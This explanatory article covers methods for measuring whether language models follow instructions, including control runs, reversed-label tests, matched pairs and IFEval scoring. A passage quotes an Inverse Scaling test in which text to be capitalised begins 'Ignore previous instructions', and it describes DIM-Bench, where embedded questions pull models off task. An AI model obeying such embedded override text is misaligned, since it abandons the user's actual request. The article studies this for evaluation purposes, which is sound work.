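# Measuring whether a language model follows instructions or only writes plausible text

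## What following an instruction means, and what can pass for it

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks for in a prompt, such as summarising a report in fifty words or leaving out a particular topic. Developers measure it to compare models and to train them. It is hard to measure because an answer that fails to follow an instruction can read just as well as one that follows it. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of automatic graders, includes an example in which the prompt asked for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical, but the second contains four e's.

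### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Every chat model begins as a base model, a network that developers train on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues whatever text it receives. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe, as if the prompt were the first line of a list. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Neither continuation is an error by the standard of the model's training, because both are plausible text.

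Two further stages turn the base model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that in instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same next-token objective as before. In preference training, people compare several answers to one prompt, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people choose.

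Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe both stages for InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of GPT-3. They first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs each. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give every prompt x and answer y a single number r(x, y). Its training raises the value of

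log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

for each pair in which the labeller preferred y₁ to y₂. Here σ is the logistic function, so the gap between two scores stands for the log odds that a person would pick one answer over the other. Reinforcement learning finally shifted the language model towards answers with a high r.

Neither stage singles out compliance. The tuning loss is summed over all the tokens of an answer, so a word that breaks a requirement counts about as much as any other word. The reward is a single number that reflects everything that influenced the labellers, including whether the answer did the task and how it sounded. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. But the same training also improves everything else that people like in an answer, including the assistant manner, the helpful, confident,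 well-organised voice of chat models. *From Tokens To Agents* traces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to the same reward.

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of instruction tuning consists of learning what good answers look like by deleting the instructions. They tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers, replacing each prompt with an empty string. A model judge (a language model that grades or compares other models' answers) then compared the result with an ordinary instruction-tuned version, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time, and the model trained only on answers won 43.3%. Three handwritten rules, none of which depends on the instruction, raised the untuned model's win rate to 24.4%. The rules slowly raise the probability of stopping, penalise repetition and shift the probabilities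 of 15 words.

Tuned models may still follow instructions despite these results. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches the link between instructions and answers. The base model gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. But the experiment shows that training without any instructions can greatly raise a general quality score, so a high score alone is not enough evidence that a model follows instructions.

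*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the newer Tülu 3 recipe, which trains a model on demonstrations, then on preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the output, for instance against explicit constraints in the instruction. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sums up the sequence as form, then taste, then judgment. The reward in the last stage does depend on compliance, but only with requirements a program can check, which excludes a request to keep a letter suitable for a grieving reader.

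### Three questions inside one score

A grader who gives the pond answer seven out of ten has combined at least three questions into one score: whether the answer satisfies the instruction, whether it does so because of the instruction, and whether it is good in other respects.

Compliance means that the answer does what the instruction asked, whatever else is good or bad about it. The pond answer does not comply, but it has surface quality, which is the fluency, length, formatting and tone that a reader notices without checking the answer against the instruction. An answer can also comply and still be poor. For example, "It is a pond. It is a pond." has two grammatical sentences and no "e", but it is not a useful answer.

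If the prompt instead asked for two sentences without the letter "z", the pond and fox examples would pass. The model would very probably have avoided "z" without being asked, because most pairs of short English sentences don't contain it. The useful comparison is with the default answer, which is what the model would write on the topic if the prompt left out that requirement. If the default answer already meets the requirement, the model complies by accident, and a pass is hardly evidence that it followed the instruction.

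An instruction can also influence a model's answer without being fully followed. The first pond sentence goes 25 letters without an "e", the most common letter in English, which would be a fairly unlikely accident. The request probably did shape the wording until the model wrote "near". Confirming this takes more than one answer. It requires a control run, which repeats the test with the instruction removed, changed or replaced.

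Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the same input under an ordinary instruction and a conflicting one. For multiple-choice questions, the ordinary instruction was to pick the correct option and the conflicting one was to pick an incorrect option. For sentiment, the models had to report the true label or its opposite, and for arithmetic, the answer or twice the answer. A model that does the usual task out of habit gives the same output as one that follows the ordinary instruction, so accuracy distinguishes the two only under the conflicting instruction.

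Of the items that a model got right under the ordinary instruction, the failure rate is the share on which it gave the same answer under the conflicting one. Without the restriction to those items, a model too weak to find the correct option would seem to follow the conflicting instruction whenever it picked a wrong one. On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model failed 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. But on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion one. All of these are small models from one family, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest current systems. They do show a more general weakness in ordinary accuracy, which is that when the requested answer is also the habitual one, a model can score well without following the instruction.

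Whether a wrong answer can still count as following an instruction is partly a matter of convention. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) uses two scores. One counts exact matches with the correct answer, and the other, "instructional accuracy", counts any answer of a type the instruction allows, even a false one. If a model is asked to name a capital and names the wrong city, it has followed the instruction by the second score, though a stricter grader would disagree. Both conventions are usable, but if a benchmark's designers don't choose between them, its measure of compliance will also partly measure knowledge.

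Recording the answers to these questions separately takes little extra work. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and also mark, yes or no, whether it failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied any constraint in that instruction. But their main metric was the labellers' preference, which combines all of these judgments in unknown proportions.

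### What counts as following

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define instruction following as the ability "to correctly parse open-ended instructions and adhere to the specified requirements". They wanted a criterion with an objective answer because, if graders cannot tell real instruction following from superficial appeal, the field may promote models that imitate good assistants without doing the tasks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which responses should be "appropriately aligned with the intended tasks". Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer what the user meant. Judging responses by what was intended rather than what was specified is closer to what users want, but it leaves more room for an agreeable answer to pass.

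On the stricter reading, a model follows an instruction only if it meets every requirement. A requirement is one separately checkable demand contained in the instruction, which benchmark papers also call a constraint or a rubric item. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) formally defines an instruction as a task description x and a set of constraints C = {c₁, …, cₙ}. Under this definition, a model follows the instruction if its output satisfies every constraint in C. The pond prompt has three requirements: exactly two sentences, no letter "e", and correct grammar with real words. Lee and colleagues record that the answer met the first and third but not the second, so it fails under the formal definition.

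The definition has a gap, though. The task description x enters the verdict only if somebody has also written it into C. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, show what happens otherwise, with a prompt from IFEval, a widely used benchmark of requirements that a program can check. The prompt is for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation, in which the letter "i" appears no more than twice. The program counts the i's and nothing else, so an output of one single letter passes. (A baseline that gives the same meaningless string to every prompt also earns some credit on the benchmark.)

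Zhou and Shbita, of IBM Research, class complex instruction following, where a prompt combines several interdependent requirements, as an ill-defined task, meaning that its goals or criteria are too under-specified or subjective for a fixed standard to determine success. One of their examples comes from ComplexBench, a benchmark of such prompts. The model must answer questions about ancient Chinese classics in at least 500 characters, and must answer questions about any other kind of book with a stock sentence saying that it is still learning about this question. The user then asks about four classic novels. The grader has to decide, among other things, whether the reply is logically consistent throughout, and reasonable graders can differ on that. If the model returns the stock sentence, it may have misapplied the rule, or it may have applied the rule correctly but not recognised the novels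 as classics. The score does not distinguish between these two errors.

This argument is strong against a single verdict on the whole prompt but weaker against verdicts on its parts. Whether a response meets the 500-character minimum has an exact answer, which ComplexBench obtains by code. Zhou and Shbita accept this. They recommend rule-based checks for decidable properties such as format, and they want designers to write down which aspects of behaviour a benchmark measures and which it excludes. People can also judge some requirements consistently when code cannot check them. Three annotators marked individual requirements, including content and style, for Lee and colleagues, and they agreed closely on the tenth of the material that all three labelled (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

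Someone still has to decide which requirements an instruction contains, such as whether "write to my landlord about the leak" includes a requirement to be polite. Splitting the instruction into a written list of requirements doesn't remove this ambiguity, but it lets other people see how the grader interpreted the instruction and object if they disagree.

### Who checks, and how many answers at a time

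Once the list exists, code, a model judge or a person can check an answer against it. For the pond answer, a one-line program can check for the letter "e" and count the sentences, though abbreviations may throw off the count. Checking the grammar takes a reader. Code is exact and nearly free, but it covers only verifiable requirements, meaning those a short program can check. A model judge can attempt almost any requirement at low cost, but it makes mistakes. Human judgments are the usual reference for both, though people are slow, expensive and also fallible. Combining these methods is common. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, rules check "hard" constraints, such as length and format, and a model judge checks "soft" ones, such as style.

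A judge or a person can grade one answer at a time, as a pass or a fail or on a scale, or can compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparison is practical because nobody has to decide beforehand how good is good enough, which is why Hewitt and colleagues chose win rates. But a comparison can produce a winner even when both answers fail or both pass. For example, many readers would presumably prefer the answer about the fox and the pond to "It is a pond. It is a pond." Similarly, the 43% win rate for answers-only training doesn't show how many of the winning answers followed any instruction.

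People also often disagree about such choices. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% and 63% between human annotators on two earlier comparison datasets, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, where chance agreement would be 50%. They argue that in many of those pairs neither answer is objectively better, and the label records a personal preference, perhaps for the longer text. For LLMBar, their own test of judges, they assembled pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction, and expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. Some of the higher agreement comes from selection, because Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs without a clear answer. Still, a comparison can measure compliance when the two answers differ clearly in whether they follow the instruction.

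## Choosing test instructions and control runs that a merely plausible answer fails

A requirement that the model's default answer already meets can't show whether the model follows instructions, so before adding a requirement, test designers need to know how often the model meets it without being asked.

### What the instruction adds to the pass rate

Finding out takes two runs. In one, the model answers a set of prompts that contain the requirement. In the control run, it answers the same prompts with only that requirement deleted, and the same check grades both sets of answers. If p₁ is the pass rate with the requirement in the prompt and p₀ the pass rate without it, the instruction effect is

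p₁ − p₀

When p₀ is high this difference has to be small, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. Dividing by the room that was left for improvement gives a normalised form:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

This equals 1 if every answer passes once the requirement is in the prompt, 0 if adding the requirement doesn't change how many pass, and a negative number if fewer pass.

In an invented example, a model avoids commas in 90% of its answers when the prompt says "no commas" and in 60% when it doesn't, so the effect is 30 points and the normalised effect is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The same model writes at least 300 words in 95% of its answers when the prompt asks for that and in 92% when it doesn't, so the effect is 3 points and the normalised effect is 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. The model follows the comma instruction better by normalised effect, even though its pass rate is higher for the length instruction.

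If the instruction never spoils an answer that would have passed, a normalised effect of 0.75 means that it repaired three quarters of the answers that would have failed. If it repairs a share r of the failures and spoils a share b of the passes, the normalised effect is r − b·p₀/(1 − p₀). In the 300-word case the multiplier on b is 11.5, so spoiling just 1% of the passing answers lowers the result by more than 0.11. Sampling error is an even bigger problem. The comma test needs about 15 answers per run to put the observed difference two standard errors above zero, and the length test needs about 540. The formula can correct for a high default rate, but a requirement with a low default rate can be tested with far fewer answers.

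*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested whether coding agents follow a project's configuration file by including an instruction to add the comment "// @tracked" to functions. With the file in place, 67.7% of 529 functions had the comment. Without it, none of 524 did, over 50 runs. On a second, larger codebase, the figures were 56.7% and 0 of 338. The default rate p₀ was therefore zero in both codebases, which makes the pass rate, the instruction effect and its normalised form equal. However, adding an arbitrary marker is a small, mechanical task, and an agent that does it might still disregard a rule about how to handle errors.

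When rules are more realistic, a model's default output may already comply with them. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) measured how often agents follow the policies a software project sets for them. Claude Opus 5, run in Anthropic's Claude Code, complied 78.0% of the time when a policy gave a direct order and 64.2% when it was conditional. Some of that 78.0% may be code the agent would have written anyway. The 13.8-point gap is easier to interpret, because the agent's default code doesn't depend on how the policy is worded.

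### Replacing the instruction with a wrong one

A longer prompt still makes sense without one of its requirements, but often not without its whole instruction. If only two sentences remain, for example, the prompt doesn't specify what to do with them. Researchers have therefore also replaced the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading one and checked whether the output changed as it should.

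In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) varied the instructions for a task in which the model has to say whether one sentence implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds. Instructive templates asked, for example, "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence holds. Moderately misleading templates set a related task, such as judging whether the second sentence paraphrases the first, and extremely misleading templates set an unrelated one, such as judging whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates added a remark about something else, such as how long to boil bonito flakes, and null templates contained only the two sentences. Webson and Pavlick scored every answer against the original task, so a model that obeyed a misleading template should have scored badly.

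T0, a model tuned on hundreds of handwritten prompts, generally learned the task from a few labelled examples just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and GPT-3 showed the same pattern. The labelled examples weaken this evidence because they reveal the task, and a person who saw sixteen of them might also ignore an irrelevant template. The results without examples are stronger evidence that the model wasn't following the instruction. T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

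The instruction did have some influence, since T0++ without examples did significantly better, on average, with instructive templates than with any other kind. Webson and Pavlick consider whether the models understood the instructions but disregarded them. They answer that a model that completely disregarded its prompts would show no consistent differences between kinds of template. Whether the models understood matters little for measuring compliance, because either way they did the usual task when the prompt asked for another.

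Kung and Peng (2023) also altered the instructions during training in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on more than 800 tasks with written definitions. In one condition, they cut each definition down to the list of permitted labels, and removed it entirely for tasks with free-form answers. These models did almost as well as those trained with full definitions. In another condition, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked examples with "delusive" ones, which had the right format but wrong answers. This also made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task.

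Their most useful control was a program that picks a permitted label at random, which scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. Tuning on a single item per task raised the model's score from 12.78% to 43%, but it also raised the share of outputs that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, so the model had learned the answer format. Replacing p₀ in the formula above with the random program's score gives a normalised effect of about 0.01 for this model and about 0.16 for the model tuned on 200 items per task, which scored 52%. A tuned model should be compared with the best score achievable by using the format alone, without the rest of the instruction. An untuned model is too weak a baseline because it usually fails to produce a permitted label.

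Kung and Peng also found that Alpaca-7B, which its developers tuned on varied user-style requests, relied more on definitions. Without the definition, its score on free-form tasks, measured by word overlap with a reference answer, dropped from 44.4 to 34.8, though its classification score dropped only from 45.1% to 41.7%. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) removed 60% of the tokens from definitions without any loss of performance. This is the least convincing of the three results, because task definitions are repetitive and a person could probably also manage with 40% of one. Replacing an instruction is a better test than shortening it because replacement changes which answer is right.

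These results are old, since the models all date from 2023 or earlier and most were small. By contrast, the agents in the "@tracked" experiment clearly did respond to a file they could have ignored. The design is still useful, and so is the warning that a model can score high on the intended task even without the instruction.

### Instructions that oppose a habit

Another way to bring the default pass rate close to zero is to ask for the opposite of what the model usually does, as Farajidizaji and Raina did with their reversed sentiment labels and doubled sums. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) varies how far the requested answer departs from the usual one. A verbalizer is the set of words the model must output for the classes in a classification task, and the paper changes only these words across nine two-way tasks. For a favourable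 film review, a natural instruction asks for "positive", "1" or "yes", a neutral one for an unrelated word such as "foo" or "lake", and an unnatural one for "negative", "0" or "no". The reviews stay the same, so a drop in accuracy from natural to unnatural words can't come from harder reviews.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones, but lost 15.7 points with unnatural ones. ChatGPT lost 11.8. When the instruction swapped the class names themselves, both models averaged about 50%, which is chance on a two-way task, but GPT-4's results varied widely by task. Its accuracy fell by only 5% on one set of film reviews and by 99% on SICK, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another. To score close to zero on a two-way task, a model has to identify the right class nearly every time and then report it under its usual name. A score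 well below chance is therefore much better evidence of an ignored instruction than a score at chance, but averaging over tasks can hide it completely.

A test with flipped labels still depends on both following the instruction and knowing the answer, so Farajidizaji and Raina counted only items that the model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing models that take images, uses a "match ratio" instead. The model first answers with the usual option letters, then under an instruction to rename them, for example by writing D for A and A for B. An answer counts if it is the renamed form of the model's earlier answer, whether or not that was correct. This keeps every item in the test, but it penalises a model that is unsure and answers differently the second time.

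Some of the clearest tests of this kind came out of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the eleven winners, three of which set a simple instruction against familiar text:

- Memo Trap (936 items) asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model chooses between "heavy" and "fonder".
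- Redefine (1,244 items) changes the meaning of a common symbol. One item sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.
- Resisting Correction (7,344 items) asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", without fixing it.

The score depends on which of two continuations the model assigns the higher probability. The organisers had contract workers answer a sample of at least 50 items from each task, and on these three tasks the workers agreed with the intended answers every time. This check was necessary because wrong answer keys would also make better models look worse.

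Training on more text with more computation makes a model better at predicting text, but it made most series of models steadily worse at Memo Trap. GPT-4 scored below chance and below all the GPT-3 models. This is very direct evidence that the test separates compliance from plausibility, since the models best at predicting text got the lowest scores. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two series that developers had tuned on human preferences or highly rated answers, so such tuning may even strengthen a habit.

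McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that writes "fonder" in Memo Trap could be starting a longer, original ending. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the downward trend reversed in larger models on six of the eleven tasks, and that a single worked example in the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all of them.

*Inverse IFEval* applies the idea to free-form answers and to models from 2025. Its designers listed the conventions in fine-tuning data and reversed them to produce 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. In one, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using lists or separate paragraphs. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.66 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 73.72, both at high reasoning effort. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked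 fifth on the ordinary IFEval but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval, with an English score of 40.28. The version of the same model that reasons before it answers scored 54.22.

However, fine-tuning data is only indirect evidence of what a particular model would write by default, and one of the eight types may not oppose a strong habit. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had the lowest English score of all, 30.43, yet reached 76.42 on the prompts that ask for code without comments, which are the largest group. Perhaps its code often has no comments anyway, or perhaps people request this so often that its training included many examples. A control run with the request deleted would show how often it leaves out comments by default. Another type tests something other than obedience. It includes a multiple-choice sum whose true answer, 1,520, is not among the options. A model gets credit for pointing this out,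 which is helpful, but fails if it does literally what the prompt says and picks an option.

### When the text to be processed looks like a request

A model with a strong habit of answering questions may solve a maths problem when asked to translate it into French. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, call this instructional distraction, and their benchmark, DIM-Bench, tests for it with 2,000 items. Each item combines one of four instructions (rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style) with one of five kinds of text: reasoning questions, requests for code, maths problems, questions that probe for social bias, and long passages that end in a question. The prompt labels the instruction as "Instruction" and the text as "Input".

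GPT-4o translated the maths problems properly 96% of the time. When the passage ended in a question, it succeeded 7% of the time at translating and never at the other three instructions. In most failures across the six models, the model tried to answer the question. Longer passages made failure more likely. GPT-4o's success rate on translation was 31% when the text averaged 362 tokens and 2% when it averaged 3,007. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on only 13% of these passages even when told explicitly to treat any question in the text as text.

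These answers can be fluent, correct and helpful, so a grader who looked only at surface quality would see nothing wrong with them. Hwang and colleagues had a model judge answer two or three narrow questions about each output, such as whether it is in French, whether it is still a multiple-choice question, and whether any options are missing. The judge was GPT-4o, one of the models under test, so it helps that a simple token count supports its answers. The passages ran to hundreds of tokens and most of the outputs to fewer than 200, far too short for a translation or a rewrite.

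The six models are from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. One of the Inverse Scaling tasks tells the model to capitalise each sentence it receives and then supplies a sentence that begins "Ignore previous instructions". McKenzie and colleagues found that models improved on this task up to a certain amount of training and then got worse, as they started to obey the sentence they were supposed to capitalise. Such a model readily follows instructions, but the wrong ones, so a low score on this design should not count as evidence that it ignores what people ask.

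### Matched pairs

To write an instruction that opposes a model's habit, a tester needs a good guess about what the habit is. A matched pair of prompts removes the need to guess. The two prompts are identical except for one requirement, and no single answer can meet both versions. For example, one prompt says "answer in one sentence" and the other says "answer in at least five sentences". The model gets credit only if its answer to each prompt meets that prompt's requirement.

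Suppose a model ignores the requirement, so it draws its answers to both prompts from the same distribution. Let p be the probability that an answer has one sentence and q the probability that it has five or more. No answer can do both, so p + q ≤ 1. The average of the two pass rates could still be 50%, but the model's chance of passing both prompts is pq, which is at most 1/4, and is zero if it writes the same answer each time. With k incompatible versions instead of two, the maximum is (1/k)ᵏ, or about 4% for three. However well the model writes, it can exceed these limits only by using the instruction.

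If the second requirement is the exact negation of the first ("use a list", "do not use a list"), the pair also measures the effect of the instruction without a separate control run. If the pass rates are a and b, the share of answers that contain a list is a under the first prompt and 1 − b under the second. The difference, a + b − 1, is the effect of changing the instruction, and its expected value is zero for a model that ignores the instruction. Li and colleagues use pairing with neutral words as labels. Each pair of words appears both ways round, with "foo" for favourable reviews and "bar" for unfavourable ones and then the reverse, so a model biased towards "foo" gains nothing overall.

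*Control Illusion* (2025) also uses demands that exclude each other, such as all capitals and all lower case, but puts both in one prompt with a rule about which has priority. Code then sorts the responses into those that meet only the demand with priority, those that meet only the other, and those that meet neither. This measures something different, whether the model respects an order of priority. The three-way count is still useful for matched pairs because it separates a model that sticks to one style from one that tries to compromise by writing in mixed case.

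Pairing each instruction with its opposite requires twice as many answers, and some requirements have no sensible opposite. "Mention the refund policy" can be paired with "Don't mention the refund policy", but reversing "Be accurate" would mean asking for false answers.

### Is it compliance or resistance to habit?

Few people want typos or wrong answers, so a model that handles prompts asking for them badly could still be dependable on the requests people actually make. A test full of such prompts would then measure how strong the model's habits are, and a user would learn very little from it.

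*Inverse IFEval* accepts that its prompts are not meaningful in practice and compares them to the problems in IQ tests, which nobody meets in daily life but which are informative about ability. This comparison needs more evidence than the paper gives. People take IQ scores seriously because they predict other things, such as results at school. Similar evidence here would show that scores on reversed instructions predict compliance with ordinary requirements that the default answer fails. The difference in rankings between the two benchmarks doesn't settle this. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct may rank high on IFEval because many of that benchmark's requirements match what the model does by default, or it may rank low on *Inverse IFEval* because that benchmark measures something else.

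Tests with reversed instructions also seem to measure things other than instruction following. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and ChatGPT improved greatly on flipped labels for sentence implication, but on flipped sentiment labels GPT-4 hardly improved and ChatGPT got worse. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be carrying out the reversal, which a model could fail to do even after taking the instruction fully into account. Requests for wrong answers may also conflict with how developers deliberately trained the model. *Absurd World* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety training led models to depart from what a task required. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 84.96 on code without comments and 32.62 on deliberately incorrect answers, but a developer might not consider the lower score a defect.

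A model's habits can also make it break ordinary instructions. In an example from *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), GPT-5 was asked to explain impressionism in at most 35 words and wrote 149, all accurate as far as the preprint reports. (The preprint calls this a 414% overrun, but its own counts make it 326%.) *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested bans on small features of style, with 120 answers for each ban. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obeyed "no comma" 99.2% of the time but "no colon" only 65.8%, because it kept writing headings like "Step 1:". Word limits are common, and a style guide could easily ban colons in headings. In the same experiments, the quality of answers collapsed under these bans even when the model complied, which is another reason to record quality separately from compliance.

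The objection is strong against a benchmark made up entirely of perverse requests, but much weaker against the general method. The default pass rate measures how far a requirement opposes a model's habits. Tight word limits, required comments and bans on headings can all have low default pass rates without being absurd, and they belong in the main score. Results on requests for deliberate errors are better reported separately.

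Neutral labels help show whether a model has a general problem with instructions or only struggles with those that conflict with what it knows. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies verbalizer manipulation to models that take images, notes that plain labels such as "a" and "b" would be enough to test whether a model can follow a classification instruction. The graded labels test whether it can override what it knows. A model that fails with neutral labels has a general problem with instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones, averaged over the nine tasks, but it almost never gave the requested label on SICK when "entailment" and "contradiction" were swapped. That suggests habit or difficulty carrying out the reversal, rather than a general problem with instructions.

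## Scoring compliance with code

A short program can score answers against verifiable requirements. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard benchmark of this kind. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including word counts, forbidden words, letter frequencies, all capitals, JSON output, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas.

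The Google team built each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen requirements to a base request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, so that a model couldn't score well just by handling one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

### How IFEval scores an answer

Each type of requirement has a checker, a function that takes the answer and a few parameters and returns true or false. For "at least 300 words", the checker counts the words and compares the total with 300. For "no commas", it searches for a comma.

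UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, a public implementation of the benchmark, shows a prompt with three requirements, on word count, commas and highlighted sections. Suppose such a prompt asks for a summary of at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three passages highlighted by asterisks. Suppose also that a model's answer begins with the line "Sure, here is the summary:". The answer has three highlighted passages and 303 words, including that line, and its only comma is in the first line.

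Strict scoring runs each checker on the answer as the model wrote it, so this answer meets two requirements and fails the ban on commas. Loose scoring also tries altered versions. It can delete the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, delete the first line, and delete the last line. All combinations of these three changes, including no change, give eight versions T₁(y), …, T₈(y) of an answer y. If s(y, c) is 1 when y passes the strict check for requirement c and 0 otherwise, the loose score is

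s_loose(y, c) = max over t of s(T_t(y), c)

so a requirement counts as met if any of the eight versions meets it.

| Requirement | As written | First line removed | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | 303, pass | 298, fail | pass | pass |
| No commas | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Three highlighted passages | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring because strict scoring rejects some answers that a person would accept. In their example, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes those words in bold, so the asterisks break the strict match. They warn that loose scoring also passes some answers that it shouldn't, and they treat it as a complement to the strict score. The invented answer is one such case, because it passes all three requirements loosely even though none of the eight versions meets all three.

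The benchmark then adds up the verdicts in two ways. Let there be N prompts, let prompt j have n_j requirements, and let s_ji be 1 if the answer to prompt j meets its requirement i. Then

accuracy per requirement = Σ_j Σ_i s_ji / Σ_j n_j

accuracy per prompt = (1/N) Σ_j Π_i s_ji

Under strict scoring, the invented example answer adds two passes out of three to the figure that counts each requirement separately. It adds nothing to the per-prompt figure, which multiplies the three scores together, because one of them is zero. The per-prompt figure matches the definition of following an instruction as meeting every requirement in it.

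The per-prompt pass rate, the share of prompts for which a model meets every requirement, falls as prompts include more requirements, even if the model is no worse at any single one. If a model meets each requirement with probability a, independently of the others, it passes a prompt with n requirements with probability aⁿ. At a = 0.9, the pass rate is 0.81 for two requirements and 0.59 for five. Real failures are rarely independent, however. With five requirements, each met 90% of the time, the pass rate could be as high as 0.9, if all the failures fall on the same answers, or as low as 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, if no answer fails more than one requirement.

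*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of requirements met and the share of prompts passed for several test sets. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 65.0% of the requirements but passed only 42.5% of the prompts, close to what we would expect if each prompt had two requirements and the model met each independently. On another set, the figures were 29.0% and 26.5%. A lower per-prompt score on a new benchmark may therefore only mean that its prompts contain more requirements, and the per-requirement score helps to check this.

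One IFEval run yields four scores, because accuracy per prompt and accuracy per requirement can each be measured strictly or loosely. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per requirement under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. IFEval scores are hard to compare unless the metric is named, since different sources use different ones. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, treats the strict per-prompt score as the main one. So does *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), following the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3% instead of 76.9%.

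### What code keeps out, and what a constant answer earns

Code gives no credit for good writing. An answer that breaks a ban on commas fails however confident it sounds, and the answer in the invented example failed the strict check because of its friendly opening line. The checker also returns the same result every time, so anyone with the answers can reproduce the score. Length and formatting affect the result only by changing whether an answer meets the requirements. For example, a longer answer is more likely to reach a minimum word count but also more likely to contain a forbidden word.

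For the same reason, a meaningless answer can pass. Zhou and Shbita tested a program that outputs "AAA" for every prompt, and it scored 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without instruction tuning, has 19.72 on a public leaderboard. The program got its points mainly on formatting requirements, such as length and letter frequency. "AAA" contains no commas and very few words, so it can meet requirements that prohibit something.

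Replacing the default pass rate with the constant answer's score in the normalised formula from the previous section gives GPT-2 (19.72 − 17.55)/(100 − 17.55), or about 0.03. Its score is therefore hardly any evidence that the instructions influenced its output. "AAA" is probably not even the best constant answer. A few hundred words of lower-case text without commas would fail the maximum-length checks but pass many of the minimum-length ones, as well as the checks for lower case and no commas. Testers can run several such strings through the checkers with very little compute and use the highest score as the floor. They still need the control run with the requirement deleted, since that measures how often a particular model meets the requirement by default.

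### When the checker is wrong

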